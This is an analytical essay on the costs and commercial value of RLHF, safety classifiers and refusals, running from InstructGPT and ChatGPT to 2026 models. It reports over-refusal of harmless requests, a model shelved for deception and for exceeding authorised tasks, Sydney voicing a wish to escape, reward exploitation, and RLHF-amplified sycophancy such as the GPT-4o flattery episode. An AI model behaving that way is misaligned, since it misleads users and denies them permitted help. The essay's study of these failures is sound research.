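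Other recipes had different tradeoffs. A model trained on STAR-1 refused 35% of the harmless prompts. One trained on SafeChain refused 2%, but its safety score was only 59.

Real users ask fewer misleading questions than these, so false refusals should be rarer in practice. However, harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 2 requests in every 1,000 are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will refuse about two harmful requests and ten harmless ones, so more than four-fifths of its refusals will be mistakes.

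The available figures for commercial products don't directly measure how often safeguards flag harmless requests by mistake. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards included classifiers, separate models that look for dangerous topics. The company had tuned them conservatively so it could release the model quickly. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user got a weaker answer instead of a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both harmless requests and real attempts at misuse.

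Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, with far fewer expected on questions about things like lab results or symptoms. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity (quoted in paddo, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, 2026). If Anthropic could remove 85% of the biology fallbacks without weakening its protection against misuse, most of them had probably been unnecessary. But without the original rates, customers can't work out how often the safeguards still interfere with legitimate requests.

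### Do restrictions drive customers away?

Leike's comparison of DALL·E 2 with its less restricted rivals is weak evidence that safety restrictions reduce adoption. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he counted DALL·E 2's safety measures as a performance tax because they made some legitimate uses harder, but he warned that the link with its lower adoption was "only correlation". People could also download one rival, Stable Diffusion, and run it on their own computers, which would have attracted users whatever its restrictions.

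A better test would compare the same model with and without restrictions. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos come close because they share the same underlying model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference in version 5.2 is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation and computer-aided design. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be noticeably smaller or larger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a different test, which covers scientific research.

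Anthropic meant to withhold the first Fable's abilities in cybersecurity itself. It reported in the model's system card that the classifiers made Fable perform much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills like writing exploits. Legitimate security teams also lose those abilities unless they get access through a verification programme.

None of the gap between Fable and Mythos comes from RLHF. Any refusal training in the shared model affects both versions equally, so if it had lowered both scores by ten points, the gap would be the same. The comparison also doesn't measure lost sales, because most customers can't choose Mythos.

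The safeguards have less obvious drawbacks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the first Fable because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, so buyers had less outside evidence of what they were paying for. To use Fable 5.2, customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse, although some are exempt for now. A law firm might object to that more than to an occasional weaker answer.

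The Chinese company Moonshot restricted Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, differently, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The missing data caused this loss, and RLHF was not involved. The model became less useful to customers who test their own systems for weaknesses, but one that scores 81% could still be very useful to an attacker.

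OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The problems reportedly included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

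This is a time-to-deployment tax, but it came from a release rule, not from training a model with RLHF. The delay also wasn't purely for the public's sake. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, so releasing GPT-6.1 on schedule might have cost OpenAI sales later. The length of the delay is also hard to measure. OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2, about a month after the planned release, but nobody outside the company can tell how much sooner it would have arrived if staff hadn't spent time on GPT-6.1.

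### Training, filters and missing data

A developer that abandoned RLHF would avoid little of the cost in these commercial examples, because they involve classifiers, missing data and a release rule. It might even need such measures more, because a model trained only to be helpful would do more of what dangerous users asked.

Each method suits a different kind of product. A developer can adjust a classifier for a particular customer, as Anthropic does when it gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, and can improve it without retraining the main model, whereas a refusal learned in training applies to everyone who uses the model. But Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out that external safeguards slow down answers and make the system more complicated, and these drawbacks apply to every request.

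Classifiers are of little use for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone has been able to download since November. Someone running it on their own computer can leave out the classifier and train the model to stop refusing. Teaching it cyberattack techniques it never learned takes more effort. That makes removing those techniques from the training data attractive for open models, even though it takes the same knowledge away from defenders.

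### What a developer gets in return

Fable's release suggests that a company may need safeguards to sell a model at all. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's protections against misuse allow the company to offer it to all users. If the alternative was to sell only to vetted organisations, the safeguards opened up most of the market, which mattered more than a few lost benchmark points. This is the company's own account, and a less cautious competitor might have released the model without safeguards, but Anthropic was not entirely free to do so.

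Within weeks of the first Fable's launch, a technique for bypassing its safeguards prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. It was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company accepted more irritation among programmers, one of its most important customer groups, to get the model back on the market.

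Refusals can also prevent scandals and lawsuits, and reassure businesses that put a model in front of the public. The real figures are mostly private, but suppose unnecessary refusals cost a developer $20 million a year in profit, and a serious scandal would cost it $500 million. Refusals then pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of a scandal by more than four percentage points. If they also bring in $30 million a year in profit from banks and hospitals that would otherwise stay away, they pay for themselves even if they never prevent a scandal.

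This sum includes only harm that people can trace to the developer. When a chatbot writes something offensive, a user can post a screenshot within minutes, but a fraudster has no reason to reveal which model wrote his emails. A company that cared only about profit might therefore spend much more on training its model to avoid offensive language than on training it to refuse to help with fraud.

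## Did RLHF make language models saleable, or would a cheaper method have done?

Language models could earn money without RLHF. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, launched in 2021. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on code, without human comparisons of answers. Within a year of starting to charge $10 a month, Copilot was earning more than $100 million a year. Its customers wanted a tool to continue their half-written programs, which a text predictor can do without RLHF.

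Most people want a model to answer their question, not continue their text, so they need one with some assistant training. It is much less clear that this training had to be RLHF, because SFT, careful prompting and newer methods of training on preferences each provide part of the same benefit for less money.

### What OpenAI's labellers preferred

The best early evidence of demand comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to compare models' answers to requests from customers whose prompts had been kept out of training. The labellers generally preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The computing needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its size, so a developer could provide the preferred answers with about a hundredth of the computing.

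Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Two of the researchers had competed to find the best prompt. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates, and the one the reward model scored highest won. This small effort closed almost half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the Bradley–Terry scale.

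InstructGPT was also trained with SFT, so neither percentage isolates the effect of RLHF. InstructGPT beat the team's 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 1.02 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with 1.73 points for the 85% win rate over GPT-3. If the scale held exactly, RLHF would account for nearly three-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3 and SFT for the rest.

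The split is only approximate. InstructGPT beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat GPT-3 with examples, although the team ranked the SFT model above GPT-3 with examples. The margins of error are wide enough to explain the discrepancy. InstructGPT also benefited from 33,000 rankings that weren't used to train the SFT model, and the team didn't test what spending the same money on more demonstrations would have achieved.

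The kind of demonstration mattered a lot. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which had learned from 13,000 demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections mostly contain tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. A developer with a million unsuitable examples could therefore have wrongly concluded that SFT was a poor way to make an assistant.

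In tasks such as summarisation, where everything should come from the text provided, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the engineer Chip Huyen pointed out in 2023 that the SFT model did so even less often, although labellers preferred InstructGPT overall. A company that wanted faithful summaries might have preferred the cheaper SFT model.

### The "InstructGPT" that customers used

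In January 2022, after a trial of more than a year, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the interface through which developers use its models. This may be weaker evidence of RLHF's commercial success than it looks because, according to a footnote to the announcement, the deployed models used the same human feedback data with a "slightly different training method".

OpenAI later explained the difference in an index of its models. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME and used RLHF with PPO only for its successor, text-davinci-003. FeedME is SFT on human demonstrations and on the model's own answers that labellers rated seven out of seven. The index also listed text-davinci-001, the earlier default, as a FeedME model.

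For most of 2022, customers who thought they were using the paper's RLHF model were using one that had never been trained with reinforcement learning. Years later, people were still arguing about whether OpenAI had misled them. The forum post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* called it a definitive case of lying, while one reader replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied but had done little to correct an easy mistake.

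OpenAI considered FeedME, a form of SFT, good enough to sell. FeedME still depended on human judgment, because labellers' ratings decided which of the model's answers it would imitate. It is therefore evidence that a company could manage without reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that human feedback was unnecessary.

### ChatGPT and the problem of credit

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on November 30, 2022. It had trained the model first with SFT, on dialogues in which trainers played both the user and the assistant, and then with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and that about 13 million people visited each day, more than twice as many as in December. By October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users, and its revenue has since grown to tens of billions of dollars a year.

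According to a 2023 article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website, RLHF had done more than any other advance to turn chatbots from a curiosity into mainstream technology.

ChatGPT's revenue can't establish whether RLHF made language models saleable, because the product's success depended on several things at once. Suppose a chatbot earns 100 with a capable base model, good assistant training and an easy interface, but only 5 if any one of these is missing. Removing the training would cost the company 95, so the training seems to account for 95% of revenue. By the same reasoning, so do the base model and the interface, for a total of 285%. Revenue can't be divided up this way, but each figure is correct as a measure of what the company would lose if it had no substitute for that part.

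Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was an alternative to RLHF, so the commercial value of RLHF is only the revenue it added beyond what an SFT-only model would have brought in. OpenAI never sold an SFT-only version of ChatGPT, so outsiders have had to estimate the difference from other evidence.

### Habryka against Christiano

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended his earlier work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). One criticism was that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making models more profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning (here, SFT) worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but thought others would have developed it anyway.

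Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. By his count, a year and a half had passed between the two releases, and no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He took this as a sign that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck that other companies would not soon have removed on their own.

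Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were for developers, and ChatGPT was far easier to try. The public also hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 was, or how much language models had improved since, so people discovered all of this progress at once when they saw ChatGPT. He believed SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

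Habryka's claim about the only difference was too strong. ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, whose underlying models were considerably more capable than the original GPT-3. But a better base model wasn't enough to cause a sensation. Jan Leike said in an interview that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year before ChatGPT. RLHF alone wasn't enough either. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, two days before ChatGPT, but the free chatbot attracted the mass audience.

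This supports Christiano on the importance of the interface, but doesn't show that the same interface would have succeeded with an SFT model. Habryka argued that good dialogues for SFT would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, including over controversial statements, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots. Microsoft, for example, shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after release, because it was posting racist messages. Christiano replied that OpenAI had almost certainly written supervised data as well, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

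Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones. If so, tests of average quality would understate its commercial value, because one widely shared bad conversation can lead a company to withdraw a product. Christiano had relied partly on comparisons of ordinary performance, while Habryka was thinking more about what would happen once hostile users tried the product.

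### A test with two models

Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Comparing these models is useful because text-davinci-002 was trained on highly rated examples and text-davinci-003 with a reward model, though OpenAI may also have changed the data between the two.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested 002 and 003 on labelling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, 002 got 91.6% right and 003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could easily be chance. Without examples, 003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than 002's, and about as good as 002's with examples.

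Scale's evaluators also judged 100 explanations, and about 75% of the time they preferred those that 003 wrote without an example to those that 002 wrote with one. In poetry, 003 rhymed on request and came closer to iambic pentameter, while 002 mostly failed to rhyme.

However, the newer model's answers to the same prompts were about 65% longer. Asked to summarise a passage in one sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for 002, and its shortest summary had 32 words. Scale found the extra material useful in many cases but recommended 002 to anyone who valued brevity. The longer answers would also have cost more for customers paying by the token.

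Scale had an interest in the outcome, since it had supplied OpenAI with human feedback and was promoting its own software for comparing models. Still, the results help to explain the dispute. A developer who could put four examples in a prompt had little reason to upgrade for classification, but a member of the public typing a question into a box had good reason to. RLHF and the chat interface therefore probably increased each other's value, which makes it even harder to divide the credit between them.

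### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft provided a second comparison in February 2023, when it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot said its name was Sydney, it wanted to escape the search engine and it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that it also claimed he was not happily married.

The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had rushed out an early GPT-4 model after SFT on sample dialogues, without OpenAI's RLHF. Copying OpenAI's pipeline in the few months since ChatGPT's release would have been very hard, and SFT was quicker and less likely to go wrong. Sydney also repeated itself, as base models often do, and got stranger as conversations continued, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the theory matched some of his suspicions.

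Habryka saw Sydney as the missing test of whether a company could do without RLHF. If Branwen was right, Microsoft had used the next-best method after RLHF and produced something Habryka called "economically unviable". He offered to bet that Sydney's failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix them with more SFT and no RLHF. Christiano accepted much of Branwen's account but thought Microsoft had trained Sydney far worse than SFT on highly rated data would allow, because text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which had been through RLHF, did not repeat themselves in the same way.

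An article in Communications of the ACM suggested the opposite at the time, that Microsoft might have tried to add an existing RLHF model to a newer base model and found that it didn't work. In that case, Sydney's problems would have come from RLHF failing rather than from Microsoft not using it.

Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. People familiar with the two companies' relationship later said that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training, because fixing its inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time. Their account supports Branwen's view that Sydney was unfinished, although "more training" could mean several things.

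The evidence conflicts on whether Microsoft used RLHF before Sydney's public launch in February. On March 1, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that an update to Bing included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which suggests that Microsoft was using RLHF by then but doesn't show whether it was in February. Microsoft executives later described a large RLHF effort on their version of GPT-4, in which hundreds of workers chose between pairs of answers. Their account seems to place this work before the launch, but Branwen suspects that most of it came afterwards. Microsoft has not published a training record that would settle the question.

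Even with that record, Sydney would be a poor test of RLHF. Unlike ChatGPT, it could search the web, so it could find articles about its own odd behaviour and add them to the conversation. Parakhin said that in long exchanges the model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern of an argument. Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations, at one point to five turns, which required no retraining. Enthusiasts disliked the limit, but Parakhin said most conversations lasted only one to three turns.

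Sydney shows that a powerful base model and a chat interface aren't enough for a dependable product, but not how well a careful company could have done with SFT.

### How far imitation and prompting can go

A few months later, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities tried careful SFT. In *LIMA* (2023), they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They wrote 250 of the examples themselves and took the other 750 from question-and-answer sites, a how-to site and Reddit.

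People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. The result against text-davinci-003 is striking for a model with so little assistant training, but the two had different base models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

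LIMA's success supports Christiano's view that a good base model needs only a little SFT to become a capable assistant. But the LIMA team warned that although the model usually answered well, an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer, which matters for a product. RLHF's defenders expect it to help most with this kind of failure, and Kirk and colleagues did find that RLHF generalized better than SFT to inputs unlike those in training.

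LIMA also relied partly on human preferences. From some question-and-answer sites, the team kept only the top answer to each question, and only if readers had scored it highly. Those readers were unpaid, so LIMA's small labelling bill doesn't reflect all the human judgment behind its data.

Prompting is cheaper still. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its RLHF-trained chat version, token by token. For about 78% of tokens, the chat model chose the one the base model ranked first, and most of the changes involved style, such as opening phrases and safety warnings. The team then gave base models a fixed prompt with instructions and three worked examples. Judged mainly by GPT-4, the prompted models matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

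A later study, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), found that this prompt still fell short of tuned models on two widely used tests of assistants. Small differences in tokens can also matter a great deal. A refusal and instructions for making a weapon may diverge at the first word, and the rest of each answer follows from that word.

Prompting also moves some of a company's costs from training to use, because every request must include the examples. A customer with access to a base model could write a similar prompt, so the company would have little to charge extra for.

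### Preferences without reinforcement learning

DPO offers a different saving, because it learns from comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, rearranged the exact solution to the RLHF objective to give the reward in terms of the new model π and the starting model π₀:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

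The last term is the same for any two answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns a lead of z points into a probability. DPO adjusts the language model until this formula fits the labellers' choices as well as possible. If labellers prefer one answer to another by three to one and λ = 0.1, DPO must multiply the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's by 59,049, as the ideal form of RLHF would.

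In theory, DPO and PPO reach the same model, but DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. PPO can therefore correct faults that never appeared in the original comparisons, but it needs more computing and may learn to exploit the reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The models had only about six billion parameters, and a short summary is a much simpler product than a general assistant.

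*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a broader comparison by Hamish Ivison and colleagues, varied the data and the training method separately. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general areas, while better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Given these results, a developer with a limited budget should improve its preference data before paying for reinforcement learning.

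### Rewards that need no preferences

DeepSeek tested how far a developer could get with verifiable rewards when it built DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. It first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of a version of GPT-4, it won only 24.7% of the time.

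DeepSeek therefore added SFT, more reasoning practice and a final stage of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with scores from reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Tülu 3, the open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used a different order, with DPO before verifiable rewards. Both developers published scores for each stage, so readers can see which stages made the models appeal to users.

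| Model | Stage added | AlpacaEval 2 before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 12.4% | 33.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Verifiable rewards | 33.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Preference and verifiable rewards | 62.1% | 87.6% |

In both recipes, the big gain came when the developer introduced preferences. R1's AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8% in that last stage, so the preference reward seems to have improved how R1 answered people more than its mathematical reasoning. The Rufus-Air recipe followed the same pattern in 2026, when its preference stage produced a large gain in creative writing.

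These are better tests than a comparison with a base model, but they favor preference training. AlpacaEval measures an AI judge's preferences, and AI models also supplied the preferences used in training. DeepSeek had its own V3 model choose between pairs of answers, while Tülu 3 relied mainly on GPT-4o. A model trained on one AI judge's preferences may score well with another judge but satisfy customers less. DeepSeek used the preference reward only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because the model tended to exploit the reward when trained on it for longer.

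R1's last stage used reinforcement learning and a reward model, but it isn't RLHF in the strict sense because AI feedback, not human comparisons, trained the helpfulness reward. Tülu 3 gave up reinforcement learning for its preference stage. A developer can now replace either the human feedback or the reinforcement learning and still get a large improvement on this kind of test.

### Which parts were worth paying for?

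The case for assistant training of some kind is very strong. Copilot shows that a few products can work without it, and clever prompts can reproduce some of its effects, but nobody has built a mass-market chatbot on an unmodified base model. The cheapest versions of this training cost so little compared with pre-training that even a small increase in sales would cover the expense.

Learning from preferences is probably worth the money too, though the margin is less certain. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over SFT is the best evidence from human judges, and the stage-by-stage results from 2024 and 2025 agree with it. The main doubt is that customers may prefer one model's answers three times in four and still refuse to pay more for them. The benefit is likely to be greatest for general chatbots, whose users write poor prompts and ask for things with no single correct answer, and smallest for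 software that performs a narrow task.

The case for RLHF, with human comparisons and reinforcement learning, depends on the date. In 2022 DPO didn't exist, and no AI judge was good enough to replace a labeller. The realistic alternative was something like FeedME, which OpenAI was already selling. RLHF worked better than FeedME for people who didn't write examples in their prompts, and OpenAI was about to open its models to millions of them. Christiano may well be right that ChatGPT would have caused a similar stir without RLHF, but OpenAI had good reason to pay a modest extra cost for a more reliable launch.

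A new developer in 2026 has much cheaper options. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change from the single pipeline of 2022 to open recipes built on SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards in 2024, then to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning in 2025. Some of the newest recipes train many specialist models and use them as teachers for one general model, which trains on its own answers. None of these newer recipes requires a developer to start with human comparisons.

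According to the same survey, the training recipes for closed models in 2024 still used many stages of RLHF. The companies with the most money and users evidently thought the extra quality was worth the money, although outsiders can't see how much RLHF added. A newcomer can avoid paying for human comparisons partly because OpenAI and others already paid for them when training models such as GPT-4o, which now serve as judges.

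## What happens when the feedback rewards pleasing the user?

Much of the evidence for RLHF shows that people approve of the results. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT model, and large numbers of people chose to use ChatGPT. But people can approve of an answer because it pleases them, even when it is wrong or bad for them. Sycophancy means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. If labellers reward it, RLHF can make a model more popular but less reliable.

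Shapira and colleagues give a simple example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. One reply tells the user they are basically right, and another explains that muscle can't turn into fat. A labeller who shares the misconception will prefer the first reply, and one who finds it kinder may prefer it too.

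### How training amplifies agreement

The paper works out exactly when RLHF makes such replies more common. It starts from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by the weight exp(r/λ). Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then:

(share agreeing after training) − (share agreeing before) = Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / Z

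The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections. Z, the average weight of all the answers, is always positive, so training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when the covariance is positive. The same formula works for any other behaviour that a researcher can mark as present or absent, such as hedging or writing a long answer.

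Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief, and the reward model scores those answers 1 and corrections 0. With λ = 1, an agreeing answer has weight e ≈ 2.72 and a correction has weight 1. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.36 and Z is 1.52, so the share of agreeing answers rises by 0.36 / 1.52 = 0.24, from 30% to 54%. With λ = 0.5, an agreeing answer has weight e² ≈ 7.39, and the share rises to 76%.

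A one-point lead means that labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons, which is a strong bias. A much weaker bias can do the same damage if the KL penalty is lighter. If labellers prefer the agreeing answer in only 55% of comparisons, its lead is 0.2 points, but with λ = 0.1 its share still rises from 30% to 76%.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model is fairly safe if it rarely agrees with the false belief to begin with. If only 1% of its answers agree, the one-point lead raises that share to 2.7% at λ = 1. But under heavy optimisation, at λ = 0.1, the share rises from 1% to more than 99%.

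A few exceptional answers can also reverse the result. If one in 20 corrections from the model that agrees 30% of the time scores 3, corrections still average only 0.15, far below the agreeing answers. At λ = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 37%. At λ = 0.5, however, the excellent corrections weigh so heavily that agreement falls to 13%. A developer therefore can't always predict the effect of strong optimisation from average scores.

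### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found earlier that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suspect this is partly because labellers sometimes share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

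Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for reward models with about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, so greater size didn't seem to help.

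Style may explain some of this. The instructions that produced agreeing answers may also have made them more encouraging, and the team didn't control for the answers' length or strength of feeling.

The next experiment applied best-of-N sampling to an SFT model, using a reward model to choose the answer. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less likely on the others, as the theory predicts. The same SFT model also became more sycophantic after PPO training. That comparison isolates the reinforcement learning stage, which few studies of RLHF's costs do, but it involves only one pair of eight-billion-parameter models.

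Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty, c, from any answer that agrees with a false belief:

c = λ log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of corrections. In the first worked example, c is 1 for any value of λ, so the penalty cancels the agreeing answers' lead and their share stays at 30%. The paper proves that this penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary RLHF model among all those no more sycophantic than the starting model. The penalty should therefore preserve as much as possible of RLHF's other effects.

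The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires software to detect when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Endorsement can be subtle, as when an answer mentions only the facts that support the user's belief. A model in training may also learn to exploit the software's mistakes. The team derived this penalty without testing it in training. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

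### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

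OpenAI combined several reward signals when it trained its ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

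An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores corrections one point above agreeing answers, while users' ratings score agreeing answers two points above corrections. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, corrections still lead by 0.4 points, and with λ = 0.5 the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 16%. If the ratings make up half the reward and both signals stay the same, agreeing answers lead by 0.5 points and their share rises from 30% to 54%.

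A user who clicks the thumbs-up button is judging an answer to their own prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this situation to produce the most sycophancy. The episode fits their conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

Before the launch, OpenAI had evidence for and against releasing the new version. Results from offline tests, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare the results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

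The company launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. They started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

User approval was therefore an argument for releasing the worse model. The main argument against releasing it was a few experienced employees' vague sense that something was wrong. This is a problem for anyone who relies on customers to reward better alignment, because a company that followed its A/B tests more strictly would have had even less reason to hesitate. But feedback after the launch, including from users, helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update within days, so users can evidently object to extreme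 flattery. A milder version that few people noticed might have passed the A/B tests and stayed in the product.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes would make it rely less on immediate approval.

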